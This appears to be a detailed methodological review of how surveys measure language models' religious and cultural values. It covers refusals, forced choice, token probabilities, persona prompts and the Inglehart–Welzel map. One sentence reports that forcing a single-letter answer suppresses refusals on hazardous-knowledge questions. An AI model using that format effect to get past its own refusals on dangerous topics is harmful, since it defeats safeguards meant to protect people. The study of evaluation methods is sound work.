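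Two of the researchers then read 100 of the unusable replies. In 95, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, typically because it was an AI. Sixty-three gave arguments for both sides, 22 argued for one side, and only 6 refused to answer. So most of these replies combined a statement about being an AI with some discussion of the issue. A "don't know" option would have described very few of them, and the researchers doubted that even a fuller list of options could cover them all.

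Researchers added increasingly forceful instructions to multiple-choice questions. The mildest was to answer only with the label of an option, and the strongest included a claim that otherwise the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. Mistral 7B complied every time. Llama 2 followed the plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt included threats. The GPT-3.5 models gave usable answers at least 80.6% of the time, while the two GPT-4 models gave almost none under any instruction. Ranking these models by their forced answers would have mixed models that complied readily with models that complied only under pressure, and included almost no data on GPT-4.

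### Written opinions on the same statements

Röttger and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B write about each statement, for example in a blog post or as a guest on a podcast. GPT-4 classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and its labels matched human judgments in at least 99% of a sample. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements when it chose an option but mostly disagreed with them when it wrote a text. Mistral did the same on 23 statements. Neither model went from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any statement.

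The writing prompts also required a clear stance, so the experiment compared ticking an option with arguing for a position, rather than forced answers with free ones. The closed format may have produced too much agreement, or the writing task too much disagreement, and the results are consistent with either. If the same shift occurred on religious statements where agreement is the devout answer, a model would look more religious on the questionnaire than in its own prose.

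Of the five statements the test lists under religion, three concern astrology, charity and luck. The other two are "You cannot be moral without being religious" and a statement about the importance of religious values at "my child's school". The counts of reversals cover all 62 statements, so they do not show how the models answered the morality statement. The school statement presupposes a child, which gives a model another reason to reply that it is an AI.

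Written answers were unstable too. Changing the scenario led GPT-3.5 to agree in one text and disagree in another on 13 statements, and Mistral on 10. Rewording the multiple-choice question produced contradictions on 23 statements for GPT-3.5 and 14 for Mistral. The literature review in *GYROval* (2026) cites work by Moore and colleagues that found multiple-choice and open answers relatively consistent, and a study by Kabir and colleagues in which apparent cultural leanings grew stronger once models could answer freely. The effect of the format evidently varies with the models and the questions, so one can't assume its direction for a religion item without testing it.

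### When the first token differs from the written answer

A next-token reading is a particularly strict forced choice because it discards refusals. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often this reading misrepresents the written reply. They gave six post-trained models 414 questions from American opinion polls, each in ten option orders, and compared the most probable label with the answer the model then wrote.

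The option with the highest token probability differed from the written reply in up to 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model, and in 13.3% for the largest. Many of these mismatches were refusals. The smallest model declined to answer up to 51.4% of the time, although its token probabilities still favoured some option. Refusals did not explain all the mismatches. A reply may also open with a word such as "Sure", and the label probabilities at that point are a poor guide to the choice that follows.

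Another of the tests counts against treating the first token as what a model would say if its training did not make it refuse. A label can be probable because it appeared in an example in the prompt, and its probability is then not evidence of a hidden opinion. When the prompt included a sample question with the answer "C", the next-token reading for the largest Llama 2 model was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under a strict instruction without an example. When Wang and colleagues changed the sample answer to "A/B/C", the choices moved towards A and B.

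Stricter instructions generally reduced both refusals and mismatches but eliminated neither. In a follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), Wang and several of the same colleagues found that written answers were also more stable than next-token readings when they altered the prompts. Shen and colleagues later found no consistent advantage for written answers across prompt styles, so the fact that users see written answers is a stronger reason to use them than their stability.

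These models are old by now, but next-token readings remain difficult to interpret. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave models descriptions of people and had them answer opinion questions as those people. On more than half of the questions, the same persona gave the same answer every time, and the models' internal probabilities were concentrated on one option. The concentration grew with each stage of post-training. So if a model puts 98% of its probability on "very important", that figure doesn't measure devotion or estimate how many people would choose that option. The models did much better at the separate task of describing the spread of opinion. Asking once for the whole distribution more than halved the error against human data.

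### Eight ways to get a closed answer

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on a much larger scale, with ten open-weight models and 32 million simulated answers. The models received descriptions of real American and German survey participants and had to predict their answers to political questions. Three methods used token probabilities. Three others restricted the model's vocabulary so that it could return only the listed options, sometimes with reasoning first or with a probability for each option. In the remaining two, the model wrote freely and then classified its own text.

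Restricted answers matched the real participants best overall, and asking for a probability for each option reproduced the spread of answers within a group especially well. Letting models reason first did not consistently help. Ahnert and colleagues also checked whether predictions stayed the same when they reversed the options or replaced their full text with letters. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the largest models scored 0.27 with ordinary readings of next-token probabilities, 0.74 with restricted choice and 0.76 with free text that the model then classified. They advise against methods that rely on token probabilities.

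Their results support forced choice for simulating people. If the task is to predict how a Catholic voter in Bavaria answered, the reply "I am an AI" fails the task, and preventing it improves the prediction. When the question is about the model itself, that reply may be the most accurate one available, and restricting the vocabulary removes it from the data. There is also no real participant's answer to check the methods against. The researchers say it remains to be shown whether their findings extend to studies of models' own alignment.

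### How often current models decline

Refusals seem to have become less common. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) put questions from the European Social Survey, on subjects such as trust, politics and the rights of same-sex couples, to ten commercial models, 20 times each. The prompt asked for a whole number on the scale but did not otherwise press the model. GPT-5.5 declined 4.6% of the time, whereas the GPT-4 models in the earlier study had resisted almost every instruction to choose. The two studies used different questions, so they don't give an exact trend.

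The models still differ widely in how often they decline to answer, from 0.8% for Mistral's large model and 1.2% for DeepSeek V4 to 19.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. To compare all ten models on the same basis, Wightman and colleagues left out eight questions that at least one model had not answered. Most of these were about controversial topics or particular institutions.

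In this case the exclusion changed each model's average similarity to European respondents by at most about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. It could matter more in a short religion survey, where some models may decline the question about God. If the researcher drops that question, the score covers only the topics on which every model gave an answer.

A low refusal rate also doesn't mean that a model has a definite view. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, mattered more. When the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends", they did so in 48.2% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model. With only two options, those answers would all have appeared as preferences. Forced choice can also suppress outright refusals. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), models almost never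 refused questions about hazardous knowledge when they had to answer with a letter, though they often refused them in free text.

Mahajan and colleagues compared each model's ranking of 16 values with the ranking implied by its choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. They left neutral answers out of the rankings. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when both tasks forced a choice. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could give neutral answers about the values in the abstract but still had to choose in the dilemmas. When neutral answers were available in the dilemmas as well, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few definite choices remained to rank the values.

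### What a forced percentage can mean

In an invented example, a researcher puts the question "Is God important in your life?" to a model 100 times and lets it reply freely. Seventy replies decline, 20 say no and 10 say yes. The researcher then forces a choice. If the 30 definite answers stay as they were, the share of yes is

0.10 + 0.70q,

where *q* is the proportion of declining replies that turn into yes. Since *q* can be anything from 0 to 1, the forced figure could lie anywhere from 10% to 80%. Among the 30 replies that gave an answer, 33% said yes. Forced choice gives the same result only if the declining replies also split one to two between yes and no, and there is no particular reason why they should.

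The figure depends on how the researcher deals with the 70 replies.

| Treatment of the 70 declining replies | Share of yes |
|---|---|
| All become no | 10% |
| Left out | 33% |
| Repeated up to ten times, then settled at random | 34% |
| Settled at random straight away | 45% |
| All become yes | 80% |

According to Röttger and colleagues, a 2024 study by David Rozado used the third rule, repeating each prompt until the model gave a valid answer and picking an answer at random after ten failures. In the example, ten refusals in a row would occur only about 3% of the time, so this rule gives nearly the same figure as leaving the refusals out. The published result would look as though the model had answered every question.

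A second model might decline 10 times, say no 60 times and say yes 30 times. Yes also makes up 33% of its definite answers, but under forced choice that share could only range from 30% to 40%. If a paper reports only the 33%, the two models look identical, although the second nearly always answers and the first usually doesn't. Reporting all three counts avoids this problem.

The same reasoning applies to averages. On the ten-point God item, how a researcher resolves refusals can move the mean by up to nine times the refusal rate. At the models' average refusal rates in the European survey, that is almost 1.9 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and less than 0.1 for Mistral's large model. Both rates come from other questions, and a model may refuse more often when asked about God.

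### When to force a choice

The main argument for forced choice is that it lets researchers compare models. Without it, the smallest Llama 2 model would have contributed four answers to the political test and Mistral 7B would have contributed 47. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), which uses the same test, defends the fixed format as "a consistent and tractable basis for large-scale comparison" but accepts that it loses the reasoning in open answers. It also cites evidence that models' political leanings point in the same direction across different questionnaires. This gives some support for comparing models on politics, but the same consistency can't be assumed for religion.

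Forced choice can also reveal a lean that does not show when a model politely declines to answer. Suppose two models always decline to say whether God exists. When forced to choose, across many wordings and both option orders, one says "no" 95% of the time and the other says "yes" and "no" equally often. Röttger and colleagues object that if a model takes a side only when forced, the side it picks does not justify conclusions about its values. This is a good objection to calling the forced answer the model's view, but a weaker one to claiming only that the model tends to say "no" when someone insists on an answer.

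Users sometimes insist on a direct answer, as in "Does God exist? Just say yes or no", and it is worth knowing how the model replies. To measure this, a researcher should use instructions that a user might plausibly write and count refusals as results, since the model can still refuse a user. Restricting the model's vocabulary or reading its next-token probabilities would measure something else, because the model isn't limited to a fixed set of answers in an ordinary conversation.

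Free replies are the right measure for claims about how a model usually talks about its own religious views. Researchers can sort the replies into the five kinds described above and publish the share of each. For ranking many models, a closed scale with separate options for declining, not knowing and "does not apply" is more practical. Researchers can then ask models that choose one of these options a second, forced question, much as pollsters ask undecided voters which way they lean. The forced answers belong in a separate column, so that readers can see how much of the ranking depends on them.

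The prayer item doesn't work in any of these formats if it concerns the model itself. "Never" and "does not apply" are both accurate, and neither shows whether the model is religious or secular. The item makes more sense when the model has to answer as a described person, because researchers can compare its answers with the prayer habits of real people who fit the description.

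## Whether belief, prayer and religious authority form one scale

Studies of religiosity often add up answers about belief, practice and deference to religious authority, on the assumption that all three reflect a single trait. For people, this is usually a fair approximation. Someone who is certain that God exists is more likely than a doubter to pray every day and to think that religion is right when it conflicts with science.

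The stronger these links are, the more a total is worth. Researchers often summarise them with Cronbach's alpha, an estimate of how reliable the total is. For *k* items with equal spread and an average correlation of *r* between them,

α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

Three items have a Cronbach's alpha of 0.82 if they correlate at 0.6, but only 0.43 if they correlate at 0.2. At the lower value, the total score loses more of the information in the separate items than it keeps.

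Belief, practice and acceptance of religious authority are less closely linked in some countries and traditions. Many people in Japan visit shrines at New Year without calling themselves religious. Some Jews keep the Sabbath but doubt that God exists, and a Quaker can be devout while rejecting any clergy. A total score puts such people in the middle, alongside lukewarm believers who have little in common with them.

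### When the same score means different things

Comparing two groups requires measurement invariance, which means that the same score has the same meaning in both. Researchers usually test for it by writing the answer of respondent *i* to item *j* as

x_ij = τ_j + λ_j η_i + ε_ij.

Here η is the respondent's religiosity, λ is how strongly answers to the item depend on it, τ is the expected answer when η is zero, and ε covers everything else. Under configural invariance, the same items belong together in both groups. Metric invariance also requires equal values of λ and lets researchers compare how widely the trait varies within each group. To compare average scores, they need scalar invariance, which also requires equal values of τ. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) tests for invariance to see whether simulated respondents can replace real ones when psychologists develop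 a questionnaire.

The prayer item is not comparable between people and models, since "never" is the accurate answer for any model. Suppose belief, prayer and authority are each scored from 0 to 10, and an average believer scores 5 on each. A model with the same belief and authority scores but 0 for prayer totals 10 instead of 15, so it looks a third less religious because of that one item. Different answers can also produce the same total, as when a person scores 7 for belief, 7 for prayer and 4 for authority, and a model scores 9, 0 and 9.

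If every model picked "never", the prayer item would not distinguish between them. When some models report praying regularly, the item mostly separates models that adopt a human role from models that don't. A researcher can drop the item, but then has to recalculate the human scores without it too.

Surveys of people often fail the strict test too. *GYROval* reviews a dispute over the emancipative values index, a World Values Survey measure of support for personal freedom and equality. Sokolov found that only the index's "pro-choice" part is invariant across countries and cultural zones. Welzel, who created the index, rejects strict invariance as a requirement. If he is right, failing the test doesn't by itself rule out comparing models with people.

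The assumption can fail badly in personality tests. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises work by Dorner and colleagues, who gave three language models a standard test of five personality traits. The models tended to agree with both statements and their opposites, by up to 1.5 points on the answer scale, and their answers did not group into the five traits as people's do. The five-trait model fitted the answers poorly even where Cronbach's alpha looked acceptable.

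### Answers that go together without a shared trait

A high alpha shows that answers correlate but doesn't explain why. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, looked for the reason in 56 post-trained models, using 29 measures of personality and attitudes to risk. For personality, they compared answers to statements that indicate a trait with answers to statements that indicate its opposite.

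Among 20,993 people, those who agreed more with statements about worrying agreed less with statements about staying calm. The correlation between the two averages was −0.82. Among the models it was +0.68, so models that agreed more with one kind of statement also agreed more with the other. The sign matters because the covariance of the two averages is

σ_b² − σ_θ²,

where σ_θ² is how much respondents differ in the trait and σ_b² is how much they differ in their preference for one end of the scale. Across the five personality traits, this preference accounted for 81% to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9% to 16% between people. It was weaker in the ten commercial models but did not disappear.

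On a religiosity scale where agreement always counts as the devout answer, the items would correlate and alpha would be high even if the models differed only in how readily they agree. Meyer and colleagues did not test religion, where this agreement bias may be smaller, but a high alpha on an unbalanced scale can't rule the bias out.

Models that imitate human respondents can also make a questionnaire look more unified than it is. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares simulated and real answers to four questionnaires, including ones on work performance and work engagement. A single general factor explained more of the items' shared variance in the models' answers than in the human ones, by 8 to 12 percentage points on average. Some of the more detailed structure remained. In all 30 models for which the analysis produced a solution, the grouping of the work-performance items matched the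 human grouping more closely than would be expected by chance.

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality, values and well-being, and found that one dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation in scores between models across all the questionnaires. Items about inner experience tended to lie towards one end of this dimension and socially desirable items towards the other. The dimension was also closely related to items on which the models agreed more when they had to answer as a typical human. Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that it partly reflects how readily a model claims to have experiences. This explanation is incomplete, because the six properties of the items that they had people rate explained only 22.1% of the differences in how items related to the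 dimension.

A religiosity survey may combine items that claim an inner experience, such as "I feel close to God when I pray", with items that do not, such as a statement about who should interpret the laws. Two models might differ on the prayer item only because one avoids describing itself as having feelings. Models can also recognise what an item measures, which could lead them to give matching answers even without a common trait. Scoring items separately avoids assuming that such a trait exists. Kim and colleagues, whose experiments shifted models' stated belief in God, kept that item separate from 13 questions about the supernatural, such as whether ghosts exist.

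### The Emory study and its two questionnaires

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Spiritual Values and Biases of Large Language Models*, used two questionnaires to assess how religious language models are. They expected mostly secular results because they assumed that internet text has little religious leaning. They list 15 models, GPT-4 Turbo and 14 open ones, most with about seven billion parameters. The models always produced the most likely next token, so the results involve no random sampling.

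One questionnaire was the religious typology from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Its 16 questions sort people into seven groups by their beliefs, practices and sources of meaning. Three groups are highly religious ("Sunday Stalwarts", "God-and-Country Believers" and "Diversely Devout"), two are somewhat religious ("Relaxed Religious" and "Spiritually Awake") and two are non-religious ("Religion Resisters" and "Solidly Secular"). Of the 14 models in the published breakdown, six fell into the highly religious groups, five into the somewhat religious groups and three into the non-religious groups, with only one classed as Solidly Secular. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had learned from a significant amount of religious text.

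The other questionnaire was an online quiz with 133 statements, each with five options from strong agreement to strong disagreement. It gives a percentage on each of ten axes. Nine concern attitudes such as sympathy or hostility towards Catholicism, Judaism or Islam, and the tenth runs from religious to atheistic. Low scores indicate a favourable view of religion, and 50 is neutral.

The researchers acknowledge that questions about practice may limit the accuracy of the results, because a model has no body and can answer "How often do you attend religious services?" only hypothetically. They also note that prompt wording may influence the answers, and they recommend questionnaires designed for language models. The problem with practice questions is particularly important for the typology, which uses practice to assign people to groups. A model that falsely reports weekly attendance can end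 up in a more religious group than one that answers accurately.

Liu and colleagues checked whether the questionnaires agree by converting the seven groups and the tenth axis of the quiz to scores between 0 and 1. They found that the models lay mostly near the line of perfect agreement, called the alignment "moderate", and took it as evidence that their methods were robust.

The table shows the six models they later used in a hate-speech detection test. The quiz column gives each model's score on the religious-atheistic axis, and the last column is explained below.

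| Model | Pew group | Quiz score | Hate-speech F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RWKV-6 | Sunday Stalwarts | 40.03 | 71.06 |
| Llama 3 | God-and-Country Believers | Not listed | 74.76 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Diversely Devout | 34.22 (for Qwen 1.5) | 74.23 |
| LongChat 1.5 | Relaxed Religious | 45.97 | 72.05 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | Religion Resisters | 54.03 | 9.19 |
| Tulu 2 | Religion Resisters | 54.03 | 55.67 |

The claim of agreement is partly right. Both questionnaires rank RWKV, LongChat, Vicuna and Tulu in the same order, with Vicuna and Tulu tied as the least religious, but they lead to different descriptions of those two models. Their quiz score of 54.03 is close to neutral, and Liu and colleagues describe both as mostly neutral, while the typology places them among people who resist religion.

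The conversion to a common scale may have hidden this difference. Dividing the quiz score by 100 would put Vicuna at 0.54, near the middle. Stretching the published quiz scores, which run from 34.22 to 55.12, to fill the range from 0 to 1 would put it at 0.95, close to the secular extreme. Liu and colleagues do not say which method they used. Either way, placing the seven groups on a line assumes that they differ only in degree, although opposing religion and having no interest in it are different attitudes.

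Some models may also not have responded to the content of the statements. On eight of the ten axes, LongChat's and Vicuna's scores add up to exactly 100, such as 49.01 and 50.99 on Catholicism. This would happen if one model agreed with nearly every statement, the other disagreed with nearly every statement, and the quiz contained almost as many statements pointing one way as the other. On the religious axis, MPT has the same score as LongChat, and Tulu has the same score as Vicuna. These scores don't prove that the models gave constant answers, but five of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested chose the same number for every item. If Vicuna did something similar, its neutral score doesn't measure its attitude to religion.

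GPT-4 Turbo's scores show another way a total could mislead. It scored 26.34 on Judaism, 27.90 on Islam and 26.21 on Hinduism, all clearly favourable, but 52.97 on the religious-atheistic axis. Respect for religious communities and personal religiosity are separate in people too, and this combination would hardly be surprising in a model that serves users of many faiths.

### The link to hate-speech detection

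Liu and colleagues then tested whether more religious models are better at recognising hate speech against religious groups. They drew on a dataset of 21,053 texts, instructed each model to act as an expert, and had it reply "Yes" or "No" to whether a text contained hate speech against a particular group. They measured performance with the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where *P* (precision) is the share of texts marked as hateful that really are hateful, and *R* (recall) is the share of hateful texts that the model finds. Expressed as a percentage, F1 is 100 for perfect detection and falls towards 0 if either precision or recall does.

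The paper reports that models in more religious groups tended to perform better. But Vicuna scored 9.19 and Tulu 55.67, and both are Religion Resisters with the same score on the quiz's religious axis, so a difference in measured religiosity can't explain the gap of more than 46 points. The four models in more religious groups differ by less than four points, and the Sunday Stalwart, RWKV, has the lowest score of the four. The table also has no Solidly Secular model, which would have been the most informative comparison.

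Results for individual targets are even less consistent with the claim. Tulu had the highest score of all six models for hate speech against Buddhists, Hindus and non-religious people, but was much weaker than the four more religious models on hate speech against Christians and Muslims. A single religiosity score can't describe this variation across targets.

A tendency to answer "No" could explain a score like Vicuna's. A model that finds only 5% of the hateful texts has an F1 of 9.2, even if 60% of the texts it marks are hateful. If half the texts were hateful, a model that always answered "Yes" would score 66.7, which is higher than Tulu's score and not far below those of the best models. A tendency to answer "Yes" could therefore raise a model's F1 and, on some questionnaires, its religiosity score. The published results don't establish that this happened, but each model's precision and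 recall would help to show whether it did.

The researchers also trained GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, on religious texts. Its overall F1 score rose from 53.30 to 54.44 after training on the Pali canon of Buddhism, 56.85 on the Quran, 59.86 on the Tanakh (the Hebrew Bible), 62.36 on the Bible and 67.14 on the Vedas, the ancient scriptures of Hinduism. Liu and colleagues conclude that spiritual content can improve performance on such tasks. They report no comparison with a model trained on a similar amount of secular text, so the gains may come from extra training in general. Knowledge of a particular religion also seems an unlikely explanation, because training on the Vedas raised the score for detecting hate speech against Muslims to 66.60, while training on the Quran raised it only to 56.30.

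### What the traditional-secular axis combines

Researchers who compare models with countries often use the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which summarises answers to the World Values Survey. Its horizontal axis runs from survival values, such as security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and political participation. Its vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and many readers take it as a measure of religiosity.

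The traditional-values axis mixes religion with several other subjects. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) lists four markers of traditional values: God is very important, children should learn obedience and faith rather than independence, abortion is never justifiable, and the respondent has strong national pride. The fifth indicator is respect for authority. The question about homosexuality belongs to the horizontal axis, so a respondent who condemns both abortion and homosexuality on religious grounds moves along both axes.

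*Measuring the Machine* explains that the map comes from a factor analysis of national-level indicators, which finds answers that rise and fall together from one country to another. National pride may be more common in countries where God matters to many people, but individual atheists can be patriotic and individual believers can be indifferent to their nation. There is no reason to assume that a model's answers are linked in the way that countries' or individuals' answers are.

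To place a model on its map, *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* first puts the answers on a common scale. For each variable, it subtracts the human respondents' average from the model's answer, divides by the respondents' standard deviation, and reverses the sign where necessary so that higher values are more secular. The example below applies these steps to invented figures for two versions of a model and then takes a simple average, whereas the real map gives the indicators different weights.

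| Indicator | Human mean | Standard deviation | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of God, 1 to 10 | 7.5 | 3 | 6 (+0.5) | 6 (+0.5) |
| Abortion justifiable, 1 to 10 | 3.5 | 3 | 2 (−0.5) | 8 (+1.5) |
| National pride, 1 "very" to 4 "not at all" | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1 (−0.75) | 2 (+0.5) |
| Independence over obedience and faith, −2 to +2 | 0 | 1 | −1 (−1) | +1 (+1) |
| More respect for authority, 1 "good" to 3 "bad" | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1 (−0.75) | 2 (+0.5) |
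| Average | | | −0.5 | +0.8 |

The model moves from the traditional half of the axis well into the secular half, though both versions rate the importance of God at 6. If the later version rated it at 9, the average would still be +0.6, and a researcher would report that the model had become more secular even though its answer about God had become more devout.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, placed models on a map with 88 countries. They told each model that it was a human being and asked all ten questions behind the map. They could place ten of their twelve models, and all ten fell on the self-expression side. The models differed much more on the vertical axis, where six scored above zero, the secular side, and four scored below. Within the same family, Qwen2.5-3B scored 3.96 and the larger Qwen2.5-7B scored −0.60. GPT-4o was close to the middle,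 at 0.18.

Two models had no position because they refused some of the questions. Llama-3.1-8B always refused to answer about abortion and homosexuality, and AceGPT-7B, an Arabic-language model, refused to answer about national pride. So a refusal on a subject other than God can remove a model from what readers take to be a ranking by religiosity.

Nguyen and Ahmad also changed the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative. This moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, a distance comparable to that between some countries. To separate noise from differences between models, they calculated

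(σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

for every model and question. The numerator adds the variation between repeated runs to the variation between prompts, and the denominator is the spread of average answers across models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, which means that the noise was larger than the differences it was supposed to leave visible. The ratio depends on which models are in the comparison, since a more varied selection would increase the denominator. It does suggest caution about small gaps on the map.

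### The Economist's placement of 25 models

For "AI models' values are very different from most people's" (June 2026), *The Economist* gave World Values Survey questions to 25 models. According to Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026), an Italian account of the results, the models were often more secular than the average respondent in every country surveyed. All except Talkie, a model trained only on pre-1931 texts, fell in the self-expression half of the map. Talkie was also less secular than the other models, but less traditional than the countries of Latin America and Africa. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen 3.6 Flash lay beyond Sweden on the map.

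Talkie's position suggests that the age of the training text matters, but it does not show which answers account for the difference. Writing from before 1931 may well give more weight to God, but it may also give more weight to obedience and nation, and the vertical axis adds all of these together.

Newstream's *The Economist zkoumal hodnoty modelů umělé inteligence*, a Czech account of The Economist's study of AI models' values, describes DeepSeek as the most secular model and the GPT models as more secular than Japan, the most secular country. The models answered in English. Nguyen and Ahmad place GPT-4o near the middle, but they told their models to answer as a human being, and the GPT versions may differ between the two studies.

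The name "DeepSeek" alone is also too vague to identify a result. Tunguz (2026), in *AI Worldviews*, reports that DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash were at opposite ends of the vertical axis. Il Post describes DeepSeek V3.2 as particularly conservative on subjects like abortion and same-sex marriage. Tunguz attributes the contrast between R1 and V4 Flash to different post-training choices, a plausible but untested explanation.

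Il Post describes Grok 4.2 as the most conservative of the models and mentions that it alone denied that stricter control of gun purchases could make the United States safer. That answer is not part of the traditional-secular axis and has little to do with religion. Even a model's position on the axis does not determine its religious answer. A model that rates the importance of God at 2 and one that rates it at 7 can have the same position if the second is less proud of its supposed nation and more accepting of abortion.

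## Whose views the answer expresses

Scoring each religion item separately doesn't establish whose views the answers express. "How important is God in your life?" assumes a respondent with a life, but a language model can answer as the assistant that users talk to, estimate what a typical person would say, or play a person described in the prompt. All three methods produce a number from 1 to 10, and a published score doesn't always make clear which kind of answer the researcher collected.

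### Three correct answers to one question

| Respondent | Example of a prompt | Legitimate answer | Standard for judging it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant | "You are an AI system. How important is God in your life?" | "Does not apply", or 1 | How the model behaves in ordinary use |
| A predicted person | "What would a typical American answer?" | 7 or 10 | Survey data |
| A persona | "You are a devout Catholic grandmother. How important is God in your life?" | 10 | Answers of real people who fit the description |

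*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* reports World Values Survey figures for this item. Americans average 6.7, but 39% choose 10, so a model predicting an American's answer could defend either 7 or 10. In China the mean is 2.8 and 52% choose 1. A model could answer 1 for itself, 7 for an average American and 10 for the grandmother without contradicting itself, because predicting a high number for a religious country doesn't make the model devout.

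Many prompts don't specify whose views the model should give. The 7 that GPT-4o gave to this item may describe the assistant or estimate what people usually say. A researcher could investigate by asking a long list of items three times, once with no respondent named, once for the assistant and once for a typical person. If the answers with no respondent named match those for a typical person but not those for the assistant, the model is probably predicting what people would say. Asking the model to explain its 7 would be less useful, because the explanation is also generated text that needs checking.

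### An average human being who resembles a Finn

In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to specify the respondent. The paper's later version covers five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. Their prompt began "You are an average human being" and continued with one of the ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, which include a question about the importance of God. They also tried nine variants, such as "a typical person", "an individual" and "a world citizen", and averaged the results. GPT-3 received only the first wording because OpenAI withdrew it before they could test the others.

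All five models were on the self-expression side of the map, and overall they most resembled English-speaking and Protestant European countries. They differed more on the traditional-secular axis. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were relatively secular, GPT-4 Turbo was more traditional, and GPT-3 and GPT-4 were near the global average. The models' positions on this axis showed no trend over time. GPT-4o's closest country was Finland, at a distance of 0.20, and its farthest was Jordan, at 4.10.

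Tao and colleagues call these answers the models' default, but the prompt asked for an average human being, and the average human being is not a Finn. This is easy to check because the map scores each answer relative to the human mean, so a model that gave the mean answer to all ten questions would score zero on both components. After the final rescaling, its position would be

(1.81 × 0 + 0.38, 1.61 × 0 − 0.01) = (0.38, −0.01),

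which is near the middle of the map. Whole-number answers can't hit every mean exactly, and the surveys don't sample countries in proportion to their populations, but neither problem seems large enough to turn the average respondent into a Finn. Either GPT-4o estimated the average person badly, or it paid little attention to the description and answered much as it would have for itself. To tell these apart, the experiment would have needed a condition that addressed the model as an AI system.

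Tao and colleagues then told the models that they were born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. This moved GPT-4o closer to the real survey answers in 71.0% of cases and reduced its average distance from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36 for Jordan, but rose from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland and from 2.40 to 3.94 for Taiwan. GPT-4o's closeness to Finland when the prompt named no country was evidently not a sign that it could represent Finns.

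These models are now old. The distances also combine all ten questions, so they don't show how well any model predicted answers about the importance of God.

### Personas on the God item

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* gives results for that item alone. The researchers described 63 kinds of people by country, sex, age group and education, and asked three open models the question 100 times for each description. Bielik, a Polish model, mostly answered 1 or 2 for Chinese personas and 5 to 8 for Slovak and American ones. Qwen3-4B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, mostly answered 7 or 8, even for Chinese personas. Bielik also did not reproduce the spread of opinion within a group. Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 37% of the real respondents chose 10, but Bielik chose 5 for this persona in 90% of runs.

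The results for the third model, Gemma3-12B, are harder to interpret. The paper's text describes it as answering 7 for nearly every persona. If so, the persona would hardly affect the answer, and the 7 would describe neither a Chinese student nor an American pensioner. But this does not fit the paper's own measure of error, the Wasserstein distance

W = Σ |F(k) − G(k)|,

where F(k) and G(k) are the shares of people and of model answers at or below point *k*. This distance can never be smaller than the difference between the two means. If Gemma always answered 7 and Chinese respondents average 2.8, the distance is at least 4.2 points, or 0.47 after division by the maximum of 9. The paper reports 0.199 for Gemma's Chinese personas. Gemma must have answered well below 7 for many of them, unless the reported distance is wrong. Qwen's figure of 0.436 is much closer to what its high answers would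 produce.

Richer descriptions may help. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) uses personas that include a person's other answers. One prompt describes an American man in his fifties in 2017 who believes in God and considers family "rather important". The model then rates how justifiable something is.

The paper's title distinguishes simulating a group from simulating its members, a difference that group averages hide. Suppose 70 of 100 people believe in heaven. A model that says yes for 70 of them chosen at random reproduces the group's result exactly, but on average it matches the actual answers of only 58 people (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58).

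Correct predictions about individuals can also have a shallow basis. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, gave three recent models some of each person's answers to surveys about vehicles and had the models fill in the rest. They compared the models with a simple program that picked whichever answer was closest in wording to one the person had already given. The models usually did better than this program, but on one survey they lost that advantage when given only 20% of a person's answers.

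Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl's comparison would also be useful for religion, which they did not test. A model needs little more than an association between the words "God" and "heaven" to guess that someone who believes in God also believes in heaven. Predicting whether that person wants clerics to interpret the law is a better test.

A persona's answer is evidence of how well a model portrays certain people, but not of what the assistant says when it isn't playing a persona. A model that plays a believer convincingly in a survey may still reply to users exactly as it did before the survey.

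### The language of the question

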